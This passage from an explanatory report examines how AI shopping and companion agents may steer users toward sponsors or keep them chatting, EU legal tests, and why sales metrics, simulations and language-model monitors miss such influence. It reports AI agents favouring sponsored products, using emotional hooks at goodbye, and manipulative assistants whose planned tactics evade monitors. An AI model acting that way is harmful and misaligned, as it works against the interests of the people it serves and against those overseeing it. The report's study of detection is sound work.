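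The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent. The paper's introduction gives 74% for high-income customers and 27% for low-income ones, and Ryan Liu repeated both in an interview with Yashee for the *Indian Express*. The results section gives 0% for low-income customers, and only that figure fits the model's overall average of 37%. The 27% matches the result for Claude 4.5 Opus, so it may be a copying error. The results section also reports a 57-point gap for Gemini, which fits neither figure.

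Poorer customers sometimes got the worse deal. In the booking test, when Llama 4 Maverick reasoned before responding, it mentioned the expensive alternative to 53% of low-income customers and 31% of high-income ones. Liu told Yashee that favoring either group raises the question of who is responsible for the outcome, and that he doesn't want people to have to pretend to be poor to get a fair recommendation.

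These tests measure what a model recommends after someone tells it about a sponsor. The customers were written prompts, so the tests don't show whether the recommendations change what people buy or want. The researchers also wrote the instructions, so the 50% for GPT-5.1 doesn't mean that ChatGPT favours sponsors half the time. OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers involve no such instruction. The result is more relevant to booking sites, shops and sponsored agents, whose operators may well ask a model to favour certain products.

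Users may have a simple defence in some of these cases. *Just Ask for a Table* extended the audit to ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tried four prompts that an ordinary user could add. The strongest, a short request for a table, reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for the open-source models and to zero for OpenAI's. A table may help because it makes the model put prices side by side, but only if the model includes the cheaper product.

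### What outsiders cannot see

No public evidence shows that a deployed assistant has shifted its users' preferences toward a sponsor's product. This is weak reassurance, because the companies hold most of the information that could reveal such a shift.

An assistant's system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, could reveal a commercial goal. One sentence about sponsoring airlines was enough to produce the results above, and a shop could add or remove such a sentence in minutes. Shoppers normally see only the replies, so they would need to compare many of them to infer the instruction. Even then, a model that favours a product without such an instruction could produce the same pattern.

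The training rewards are harder still to infer, and they matter even if the prompt only tells the agent to help. Outsiders would need to know whether training rewarded purchases, clicks or return visits, and by how much. OpenAI's ad system selects ads partly on "expected relevance and outcomes", but that describes how ads are chosen, not how the chat model is trained.

Conversation logs could show which arguments an assistant used and how users' stated wishes changed. OpenAI promises to keep these logs from advertisers, who receive only totals such as views and clicks. This protects users' privacy but leaves advertisers with little data to show researchers. With sponsored agents, the business does receive the messages people send to it, so both OpenAI and the business could have useful records.

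The companies also run experiments whose results outsiders rarely see in full. In March 2026, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its ads, without publishing the figures or saying what the metrics were. Earlier experiments, in which people were satisfied with manipulative agents, suggest that a person's preferences can change while their trust in an assistant stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* publicises the results of an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads, but readers can't tell from that figure how many of the shop's customers would have bought anyway.

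OpenAI and several measurement firms are piloting better tests, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* (2026) calls geo-based incrementality tests. In such tests, an advertiser typically runs ads in some regions and withholds them in others. Comparing the regions could show how many sales the ads caused. Learning whether the ads also changed people's preferences would require surveying people in both kinds of region, and nothing suggests that the pilots do this.

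Qiu and Mei argue that commercial influence is trustworthy only if outsiders can identify it, estimate its size by comparison with a version of the system without it, and contest it. A label on an ad helps outsiders identify the influence, but the comparison needed to estimate its size is missing for the assistants people use. European law requires a similar comparison.

### Two legal tests with a "what if" in them

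In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI announced the arrival of its ads in Europe. Two European Union laws limit how far an assistant may influence a purchase, and both depend on what the person would have done without that influence.

Under the older one, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour, or is likely to. Material distortion means using a practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", leading to a purchase or similar decision that the consumer "would not have taken otherwise". Separate rules cover misleading statements and omissions, including failure to reveal commercial intent that isn't apparent from the context.

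Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, adopts much of the directive's wording. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they "would not have otherwise taken". That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, a condition the directive does not have.

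| What an authority would have to show | Directive | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practice | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique |
| Effect on the decision | A different decision by the average consumer, or the likelihood of one | A different decision by a person or group |
| Harm | None beyond the distorted decision | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

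According to the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, an authority has to show the likely effect on an average consumer's decisions, not prove what a particular shopper would have bought. Those decisions include ones made before a purchase, such as entering a shop. The ideal evidence would be an experiment in which some shoppers talk with the agent as deployed and others with the same agent without its commercial instruction. A difference between the groups as large as the one in the eBook experiment, together with proof that the agent hid its goal, would make a strong case.

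The average-consumer standard is harder to apply to an adaptive agent, which may pressure only the few users who seem likely to give in. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive partly allows for this, because it judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on that group's average member. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice also accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. An authority would still need the conversation logs to find out whom the agent had singled out.

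Some hidden advertising can be found unfair without proof of what the user would otherwise have done. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without clearly disclosing paid placement. If a court treated an assistant's product suggestions as search results, an undisclosed payment for a higher position would be enough to make the practice unfair. This is probably the easier way to challenge an assistant that conceals its sponsors.

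The AI Act's ban on manipulation sets a higher bar. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, and the Act's preamble states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves prohibited. The guidelines count financial loss as a possible harm and treat highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data as a potentially manipulative technique. Paying a few extra euros for a T-shirt would hardly be significant harm to one shopper, but a payday loan could be. The audit shows only that models suggest such loans, not that they use a prohibited technique or that anyone borrows as a result.

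Authorities could not issue fines under Article 5 until August 2025, so there is little or no case law on how they would apply it to a sales conversation. Consumer authorities have begun to look at chatbots for other reasons. In June 2025, for example, Italy's consumer authority began investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about false answers.

Both tests concern decisions, so an authority doesn't have to prove a preference shift, and proving one wouldn't be enough. If the agent misleads the T-shirt shopper about how long the premium shirt lasts, the false claim clearly impairs her ability to make an informed decision. If it only gets her to care more about what she wears, an authority would have to show that the agent weakened her judgement, for example by hiding that it worked for the brand or by inventing a deadline. If it changed her mind openly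 and with accurate information, she would have little protection under either law.

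## Why offline conversion measures can miss a shift

An operator that wants to know whether its agent changes what customers want would probably start with the figures it already has. Most of these are offline measures, taken from sales records, logged dialogues or simulated customers. They are easy to collect, and some measure well how much an agent sells, but they give little evidence of why people bought.

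### Thirty extra sales

Suppose a shop randomly assigns 1,000 visitors to a site without an agent and another 1,000 to the same site with one. Without the agent, 100 people buy something, and with it 130 do, so conversion rises from 10% to 13%. The agent could have produced the 30 extra sales in at least three ways.

Conversion would be 13% under any of three explanations for the extra buyers. The agent may have helped them find a product that fits, for example by knowing which brand makes a black T-shirt in an unusual size. It may have pressed them into purchases they regret, perhaps by claiming that only two shirts were left. Or it may have given them a new want, so that people who came for something to paint the kitchen in left caring about premium cotton.

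Random assignment establishes that the agent caused extra sales. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the calculation uses only the number of buyers in each group. A trial with a million visitors would narrow the interval without showing whether the agent served the buyers well, pressured them or changed their preferences.

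The shop could also count returns, let buyers choose again some weeks later without an agent, or ask visitors before and after the conversation how much price, comfort and durability matter to them. The table shows which explanations the shop could tell apart with each measure.

| Further measure | Good fit or regret? | Good fit or new want? | Regret or new want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Yes | No | Yes |
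| Delayed second choice | Yes | Only if the new want has faded | Only if the new want has lasted |
| Ratings before and after | No | Yes | Yes |

Returns reveal regret only when buyers who regret a purchase send it back. Suppose customers normally return 10% of orders. If half of the 30 extra buyers return theirs, the shop gets back 25 of its 130 orders, or 19%. If only 6 of the 30 do, the rate is 12.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12.3%, the shop would need about 2,900 buyers in each group, which means more than 50,000 visitors at these conversion rates. Even in a larger trial, returns cannot distinguish buyers who found a shirt that suited their existing preferences from buyers whose preferences the agent changed, because both groups keep the shirt.

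In the delayed choice, the shop might offer each buyer a free exchange for anything else at the same price. Someone who found a good fit would keep her shirt, and someone who regretted the purchase would swap it. A buyer who had newly come to want premium cotton would keep the shirt if she still cared about it. If that want had faded as quickly as the shifts Simon et al. measured, she would swap the shirt, and the shop couldn't distinguish her from a buyer who had been pressured.

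The ratings have to be of features rather than of the shirt, because a shopper might rate the shirt higher merely because she learned that it comes in her size. Feature ratings can reveal the new want if a holdout group answers the same questions, but they can't separate a good fit from regret. Returns and ratings together can distinguish all three cases, at least when the 30 buyers are all of one kind, but in a real shop they would be a mixture.

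The 30 is also a net figure. The agent might have persuaded 45 people to buy and put off 15 who would otherwise have bought. Conversion can also stay the same while people's choices change. If the same 100 people buy with or without the agent, but it moves 40 of them from the cheap shirt to the premium one, conversion is 10% either way.

In the eBook experiment, the persuasive agent almost tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with search, but it did not significantly change the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar. Salvi and colleagues call this second share the sales rate and had predicted that chat agents would raise it. A shop that tracked only the sales rate might have concluded that the persuasive agent had no effect.

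### Staying longer without enjoying it

Many operators also track engagement, such as how long people stay or how many messages they send. A study of companion apps shows that engagement has the same weakness as conversion. These apps offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support and earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so their operators have a reason to keep people talking.

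De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user and collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as guilt or a hint that they would miss something. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

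A follow-up experiment tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people who had just chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. When the companion replied with a neutral goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective reply was the hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average.

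In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged, so people did not stay because they were having more fun. Anger also helped explain why people sent more messages after manipulative replies, though not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. In a count of messages, "You can't stop me" counts the same as a friendly remark.

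The hook arguably creates a want, because withholding something makes people want to hear it. That want is narrow and probably ends within a message or two, so it is hardly evidence that a chatbot can change someone's tastes. The experiments also measured time and involved no purchases. But they show that a metric the operator wants to raise can rise because people are curious, annoyed or polite, and a sales agent could easily use the same hook on a shopper about to close the window.

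### Judging a new agent by an old agent's conversations

Testing a new agent on customers is slow and can lose sales, so developers often try to predict its results from an older agent's past conversations. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation because the conversations come from a different policy than the one they want to judge.

A survey, *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), describes the standard method. Each logged conversation τ gets a weight:

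w(τ) = π_new(τ) / π_old(τ)

Each conversation's weight is its probability under the new agent divided by its probability under the old one. The developer multiplies each conversation's reward by its weight and averages the results, so conversations that the new agent is more likely to produce count for more. The developer doesn't need to know how likely each of the shopper's replies was. At the same point in the same conversation, she is equally likely to give a particular reply whichever agent wrote the messages, so those probabilities cancel out and the ratio depends only on the agents' choices.

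Suppose at each turn an agent either asks a neutral question or praises the premium shirt. The old agent praises it 10% of the time and the new one 90% of the time. A conversation with four turns of praise has a probability of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 under the old agent and 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 under the new one, so its weight, the ratio of the two, is 6,561. A log of 10,000 four-turn conversations with the old agent will contain about one such conversation. It adds 66 percentage points to the new agent's estimated conversion if the shopper bought, and nothing if she didn't. There is a 37% chance that the log contains no such conversation.

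The estimate is right on average over many logs, but an operator has only one log. According to the survey, the variance is high when the new policy is very different from the old one. A common remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 100, the shopper who heard nothing but praise adds at most one percentage point to the estimate. Capping makes the estimate steadier, but it also gives little weight to what the new agent does most of the time.

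A language model writes whole sentences rather than choosing between two moves, and its predecessor would almost never have written many of them. The assistant that sold *Norwegian Wood* did it by asking whether it was exciting to try new genres. If an older assistant never asked such a question, its logs contain no answers to it, and weighting the logs differently can't supply them.

Developers can instead use the logs to train a model of the customer and have the new agent talk to it. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) warns that such a model's errors accumulate over a conversation. A slightly unrealistic reply from the model changes the agent's next message, which leads the model further from anything in the logs.

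*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these models are biased from the start. Developers often label each logged conversation after it has ended, then train a simulated user to behave according to the label. If the label is "bought a shirt", for example, the simulated user has in effect learned how the conversation will end, and may move towards a purchase whatever the agent writes. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when the agent differs from the one in the logs, this flaw makes the variance of the resulting measures grow geometrically. They also propose simulators that avoid the flaw, and report that these work well with agents they have not seen before.

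*Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by contrast, argues that developers can evaluate a dialogue system on a fixed collection of conversations it took no part in, even ones between two people. The method trains a critic, a model that estimates how much reward will follow each of the system's actions. If the collection shows desirable behaviour, the developer can count every conversation in it as a success.

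Counting a conversion as a success is reasonable for tasks like booking a table, where the user arrives with a goal and the system either meets it or doesn't. It is much less reasonable for sales. If the collection includes a conversation in which someone talked a shopper into the premium shirt, counting it as a success assumes she wanted that shirt, when the operator was supposed to find out whether she did.

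*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) adjusts offline scores to match the results of later live experiments, but still treats those experiments as the standard for decisions. This could make forecasts more accurate, but a forecast gives no more information than the result it predicts. A perfect forecast of the shop's trial would be 13%, whether the agent had helped the extra buyers, pressured them or made them want something new.

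### Records that contain the agent's own influence

Logs have another problem, which better statistics would not solve. Companies infer people's preferences mainly from their past behaviour, so an agent that influences a user's behaviour also influences its own evidence about what that user likes. According to Franklin and colleagues, the industry has largely dropped systems that also use people's own ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well.

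Suppose the T-shirt shopper buys the premium shirt after the agent praises it. The shop's records now show that she likes premium clothes. On her next visit, the agent starts with premium shirts and she buys another, which seems to confirm the record. After five visits, an auditor reading the logs will see an agent serving a stable, well-documented taste. The evidence that she originally wanted a cheap shirt for painting the kitchen is in the first conversation, which the shop may not have kept.

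The effect can also spread to people who have never talked with the agent. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who behave alike have similar preferences. If an agent moves a thousand shoppers toward premium shirts, the recommender may start to recommend premium shirts to everyone who behaves like them.

This can make a penalty on induced shifts ineffective. In the earlier example, the penalty for raising the chance of a sale from 0.1 to 0.3 was enough to make praise unprofitable. Suppose the agent has praised the shirt to every customer for a year before the operator estimates the baseline from its records. The estimated baseline is then 0.3, so the induced shift appears to be zero, no penalty applies, and praise is the best policy again.

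Standard engagement metrics don't show whether a user's preferences have shifted. Carroll and colleagues call them "preference-change-agnostic" because the metrics assign no value, positive or negative, to a change in what the user prefers.

### Purchases made somewhere else

The operator often can't see the purchase, because it happens somewhere other than the conversation. A shopper might ask ChatGPT to compare espresso machines, then buy one two days later after typing the shop's name into a search engine. Most shops would credit that sale to the search engine, because they use last-click attribution, which assigns a sale to whatever link brought the buyer to the site.

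*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) compares ChatGPT with other sources of visitors for 973 online shops between August 2024 and July 2025. ChatGPT's links to shops were unpaid during this period. The data contain about 50,000 purchases by people who clicked these links and 164 million by people who arrived in other ways.

ChatGPT looks unimportant when judged by last clicks. It supplied less than 0.2% of visits. Its visitors were more likely to buy than people who clicked on social media advertisements, but less likely than visitors from any other source. After adjustment for the website, device and month, visitors from unpaid search results had 13% higher odds of buying than those from ChatGPT, although this gap disappeared in several of the researchers' checks.

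These figures cover only people who clicked and then bought on the same visit. Kaiser and Schulze acknowledge that last-click attribution understates the role of sources people use mainly to discover products, and many people use chatbots this way. The data can't show how large the understatement is. The study is also descriptive, and people who follow ChatGPT's links may differ from other shoppers in ways that affect what they buy. Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data but had no say in the analysis.

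One of the trends in the data might involve a preference shift. Over the year, visitors from ChatGPT became more likely to buy, but their average order got smaller. Kaiser and Schulze suggest that people may have gone straight to what they wanted and browsed less, or that the chatbot may have made them more conscious of price by showing them alternatives. Learning that a cheaper machine existed would be a belief shift, while coming to care more about saving money would be a preference shift, and one that benefits the shopper more than the shop. We can't tell from an order total which of these happened.

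A holdout group inside the shop would not reveal the influence of an outside agent such as ChatGPT. If the shop switches its own agent off for half of its visitors, both halves still include people who talked to ChatGPT before they arrived, so ChatGPT's effect cancels out in the comparison. The shop can also miss its own agent's influence. A shopper might learn from the agent to care about heavy cotton, leave, and buy the shirt from a competitor. The shop would record a failed conversation, although the agent had changed what she wanted.

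### Selling to simulated customers

Unlike old logs, simulated customers can respond to anything a new agent writes. A developer can also run thousands of conversations with them overnight at low cost. Both sales benchmarks that Tannenbaum used for Javo rely on simulated customers.

*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SalesLLM, an offline conversion measure built from 1,805 sales scenarios in Chinese and English. A language model plays a customer with an age, a job, a set of motives and an assigned inclination to buy. The agent has up to 20 rounds to sell something, such as a consumer product or a financial service. Half of the score comes from a classifier that places the customer on a five-step scale from insulting to clearly intending to buy. The other half comes from a language model that rates the selling on criteria such as whether the customer agreed to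 a specific next step and whether the agent resolved objections.

SalesLLM's scores correlate well with those of human raters (0.86), so it probably measures what people recognise as good selling. But it doesn't measure whether the customer's priorities changed during the conversation, or whether she would be happy with the purchase a month later.

The scores also depend heavily on which model plays the customer. Su and colleagues trained a model for this role, CustomerLM, on more than 8,000 sales conversations and compared it with GPT-4o. Across 15 sales agents, the scores with the two customers correlated at 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English. The agent that did best in Chinese with CustomerLM ranked eighth with GPT-4o. Tannenbaum ran every model against both customers for this reason.

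In a follow-up test, agents made a second attempt to persuade customers who had already declined. When a customer asked for time to think, one agent, Doubao-1.5-pro, offered a limited-time discount, mentioned how popular the product was and warned that it might run out. The customer, played by CustomerLM, went from politely putting the agent off to refusing outright. As the customer, GPT-4o was easier to persuade and tended to stay polite under this kind of pressure, so a developer who tested only with GPT-4o would not have noticed the damage.

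In SalesLLM, the simulated customers who agreed to buy had an average assigned inclination of 0.33, compared with 0.31 for those who didn't. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark doesn't just reproduce the inclination they wrote into the prompt. That is a fair point, but the small difference is also a reason to doubt the customers' realism, because real shoppers who arrive keen to buy presumably buy more often than those who don't. Scores did fall steadily as Su and colleagues made the customers more difficult, so the instructions had some effect.

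The other benchmark, *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), gives its customers more specific reasons to resist. An agent tries to sell Samsung phones in India to 12 fictional customers, each with a budget, a main fear and something that makes them warm to the agent. Meena, for instance, is afraid of paying for features she won't use, and warms up when the agent shows her a real use for them.

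SmartSalesBench records a purchase when the customer uses one of 18 phrases, such as "okay send the link", or responds positively soon after the agent mentions a payment link. If Meena asks for the link, the agent may have found her a cheaper phone without the extra features, worn her down, or made her want a better camera. These are the three explanations for the shop's 30 extra sales, and SmartSalesBench records the same conversion for all of them. It also rates things such as how well customers keep up their resistance, but not whether the phone suits them.

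Conversion in SmartSalesBench ranged from 24.2% to 72.6%, depending on which of four small language models generated the conversations. Teja and colleagues used the model with the lowest conversion for their main experiments because its customers resisted most. Some of their tables are also inconsistent. In one, the selected model's customers slip into helping the salesperson about 1% of the time, and in another, 7%, which makes it hard to know how well the simulation works.

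### Customers who never walk away

Neither benchmark compares its simulated customers with people deciding whether to spend their own money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) makes that comparison, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their adult child, and 793 of them paid.

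Chen sampled 374 of the conversations, roughly half of them with parents who eventually paid. At three points in each, a language model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. Another model, given no information about how the conversation ended, then classified both this message and the parent's actual one. The real and simulated parents were responding to the same conversations, so differences in what the agent had said could not explain the results.

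| State of the customer | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

In conversations that ended without a payment, simulated customers resisted about half as often as real ones and considered the purchase almost twice as often. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" The simulation made customers who were losing interest appear to be considering the purchase, but it did not increase the share of non-buyers who seemed about to pay, which was 4.3% in both cases.

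Chen's conclusion that the simulation reproduced buyers almost exactly is true of their average distance from a purchase, but the table shows that the simulation overstated the share of buyers considering a purchase by 13 percentage points. The error was larger for non-buyers.

As a fix, Chen told the simulated customer that it might be bored, impatient or uninterested, and the average error across all customers nearly vanished. But simulated buyers were now too resistant, while simulated non-buyers were still slightly too interested. The simulated customers refused more often, but their refusals didn't match those of real customers. A developer who checked only the averages would have thought the problem was solved.

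The error was also larger after some sales tactics than others. Right after a pitch, 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones were considering the purchase, compared with 3.5% and 4.7% after a neutral question. Someone comparing tactics on these simulated customers would therefore overestimate how well pitching works, and an agent trained on them could learn to pitch too much. This is a concern for methods like the one Wang, Cai and colleagues used for car sales, although they did train their simulated customer to behave realistically.

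The data don't quite support Chen's further claim that simulated customers reward the tactics that drive real ones away. Real customers resisted in 12% of cases after a pitch and in 40% after the agent had tried to reassure them. The gap doesn't mean that reassurance is worse, since agents reassure people who are already doubtful. Because the choice of tactic depended on the customer, the figures can show that the simulation is too optimistic about pitching, but not how pitching affects real people.

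The study has other limits. It covers one service in one country, where parents may prefer an indirect "busy" to a plain no. A language model assigned all the labels, and no person checked them. The result still held when Chen used another company's model for the labelling, and when a different model played the customers.

All of this concerns readiness to buy. Simulated customers are probably an even worse guide to preference shifts because, as in the simulations described earlier, the designers decide how easily a customer's wants can change. Simulated customers also don't go on to wear the shirt, tire of it or return it. Developers can still use these simulations to learn how an agent behaves, for example whether it hides the cheaper product.

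### What returns, repeat purchases and complaints would catch

A shopkeeper could reasonably object that no shop relies on conversion alone. People who regret a purchase return it, complain, or don't come back. Real customers do these things despite the inconvenience, so their behavior is arguably better evidence than a rating on a 100-point scale. A shop that depends on regular customers also has good reason to track returns, complaints, and repeat purchases. If an agent were harming customers on a large scale, these figures ought to show it within a few months.

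This is largely right for the regretted purchases among the 30. An agent that invents shortages or lies about the fabric will eventually cause returns and angry messages, and a shop with a holdout group can measure the increase. Two trials in working shops compared returns with and without an agent and found no increase, which is evidence against the worst possibilities. Repeat purchases also reflect the unhappy customers who didn't bother to return a 12-euro shirt.

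Returns and repeat purchases would still miss some regret. People can't return a holiday they have taken, and they may not buy another mattress or car for ten years. An agent may also mistreat only a few people, as the simulated therapist did when it targeted 2% of its users. If an agent pressures 2% of buyers into a purchase and half of them return it, a return rate of 10% rises only to 10.8%.

People complain only when they notice that something is wrong. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange in which a companion app responded to a goodbye, and asked whether they would stop using the app or speak badly of it. On a 100-point scale, the intention to leave was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 70 after it begged the user to stay. When the chatbot tried to hook the user with "one more thing", the score was 43, about the same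 as after the neutral reply, and people were no more inclined to speak badly of the app. Yet this tactic had kept people longest. The participants were imagining themselves as users, so real users might behave differently. But an app that dropped whichever tactics drew complaints would probably keep the most effective one.

People also can't complain about missing an option they didn't know about. If the agent leaves the cheap T-shirt out of its suggestions, the shopper gets a decent shirt and is content to keep it. Someone who buys the sponsored headphones because the agent asked about comfort and not about sound is likewise content to keep them. Return rates don't capture cases where the agent puts someone off a product that would have suited her, because she never ordered it.

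A shift is hardest to detect when the new preference lasts. A shopper who has come to care about premium cotton keeps the shirt, buys another in the spring and recommends the shop to a friend. Returns and complaints stay low and repeat purchases rise, so the shop's figures improve the more thoroughly the agent has changed her preferences. The figures would be the same whether she already wanted to dress better or the agent had gradually persuaded her to be less thrifty.

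## How a shift can be detected

A shop's sales and returns can look healthy while its agent changes what customers want, so detecting a shift requires other measurements. Transcripts can reveal promotional conduct, where the agent treats some products better than others, but not whether that changed what customers chose or wanted. Detecting a choice shift requires comparing what people pick with what they would have picked otherwise, while detecting a preference shift requires asking them what they want, ideally more than once. An outsider can collect transcripts by chatting with the agent, but usually only the operator can decide which agent a customer gets.

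### How the agent describes each product

The simplest transcript test, from the eBook experiment, compares how often an agent uses each sales technique for sponsored products and for unsponsored ones. Suppose an agent presents one sponsored shirt and four others in each of 100 conversations. If it uses superlatives for 90 of the 100 sponsored shirts and 60 of the 400 others, the rates are 90% and 15%, a gap of 75 percentage points.

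Salvi and colleagues found gaps like this, and the quality of the books couldn't explain them because the software had picked the sponsored ones at random. In a real shop, a sponsored shirt may get more praise because it is better. An auditor with access to the agent's instructions can control for this by comparing descriptions of the same shirt with and without instructions that name it as sponsored. Without that access, the auditor could compare conversations from before and after a sponsorship deal began, but the operator may have changed the agent in other ways at the same time.

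Comparing descriptions misses steering outside them, such as the slanted question about headphones or the cheap T-shirt that the agent never mentions. A small gap between descriptions also doesn't prove that the effect is small. The eBook agents told to be subtle mostly stopped giving other books flat descriptions, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as expected by chance.

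### Language models as monitors

A language model can read far more transcripts than a person can, and Zac and Gal's neutral model had some success at spotting manipulative framing. Some monitors don't need to know who the sponsor is. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes two classifiers that predict whether a chatbot's answer contains a hidden advertisement using only its text, which is often all an outsider has. Operators can change how their advertisements are written, so *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) studies how well such detectors work across different styles of advertisement in the answers of chatbots that look up documents before replying.

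In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested how much a monitor misses by generating conversations in which they knew which assistants were manipulative. Language models played the users, each of whom had a short personality description and a decision to make, such as what to eat for lunch, whether to invest their savings in stocks or whether to report misconduct at work. About four in five assistants helped the user. The rest had instructions to lead the user to a decision that contradicted the user's goals. The assistant made one recommendation and, in some conversations, a second after the user responded.

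The monitor was also a language model. It summarised what each speaker seemed to intend, then used the summaries and the conversation to decide whether the assistant was manipulative. One version answered yes or no, and the other gave a score from 0 to 10, with 2 as the threshold for flagging a conversation.

| Monitor's answer | Manipulative assistants missed | Honest assistants wrongly flagged |
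|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1,077 of 1,472 (73%) | 15 of 6,520 (0.2%) |
| Score with a threshold of 2 | 295 of 1,472 (20%) | 129 of 6,520 (2.0%) |

The scores look much better, but a false-alarm rate of 2% matters when manipulation is rare. Suppose a shop's agent manipulates 2% of its customers, the share that the simulated therapist targeted. In 10,000 conversations, the scoring monitor would catch 160 of the 200 manipulative ones and wrongly flag about 194 others, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The yes-or-no monitor would wrongly flag only about 23, but it would miss 146 of the 200 manipulative conversations. The scoring monitor also wrongly flagged 7.4% of honest assistants in the conversations about misconduct at work, compared with 1.0% in those about savings.

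Some of the manipulative assistants planned their strategy before the conversation. Their conversations got lower manipulation scores for every kind of decision than those of assistants that didn't plan. Users also accepted their advice more often, in 14.7% of cases compared with 2.1% after one recommendation, and in 35.8% compared with 5.6% when the assistant could make a second. Assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user directly, while those with a plan often agreed first, then dwelt on the risks of what the user wanted, and only later suggested something else.

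The monitor therefore seems to be best at catching the manipulation that is least likely to work. The evidence comes from simulated users and from models that are old by 2026 standards (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), so the exact rates probably don't apply to current agents. The task may also have been easier than monitoring a shop's sales agent, because these assistants had to oppose what the user had said they wanted, while a sales agent can often promote a product without contradicting the shopper.

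Smith and colleagues had worse results when they tried to build a monitor for subtler manipulation. Two of them labelled 100 replies from an agent with a hidden goal, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so they abandoned the monitor. If two researchers who study manipulation often disagree about whether a reply is manipulative, it is unclear what a monitor should flag.

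### A barking dog

A monitor can also warn people while they are still talking to the agent. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits next to the chat and barks when a monitor detects one of five kinds of manipulation: brand bias (favouring a product by describing it more warmly), flattery, claims to have human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user never raised, and harmful advice.

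The experiment had 150 American participants, 30 in each of five groups. Each participant planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then researched a presentation about social media. The chatbot was instructed to be manipulative in ten of its 28 messages, each of which led to a choice. In one, it called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described it in two or three warm sentences, but gave a nearby alternative only one plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings, which participants could check.

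The control group had no help. Before the chat, two groups read a briefing about the five kinds of manipulation, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. During the chat, the other two groups saw the dog bark, with the suspected kind of manipulation and a question to think about. One of these groups could dismiss the question, and the other had to answer it in writing before continuing. All participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

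| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning they had to answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

People didn't notice significantly more manipulation in any group. Flagging manipulative messages was the main preregistered outcome, and 80% of participants flagged none. Average ratings of how much manipulation there had been were also similar across groups, ranging from 3.1 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. But the warning that people could dismiss reduced by 18 percentage points the share of steered choices that followed the chatbot. Half of the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group that saw this warning.

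In the groups with the dog, flagging may be a poor measure of whether people noticed manipulation, because someone who has just heard the dog bark at a message has little reason to report it too. That doesn't explain why their final ratings were no higher. Perhaps the warnings made people pause and check a hotel's price without convincing them that the chatbot was manipulative.

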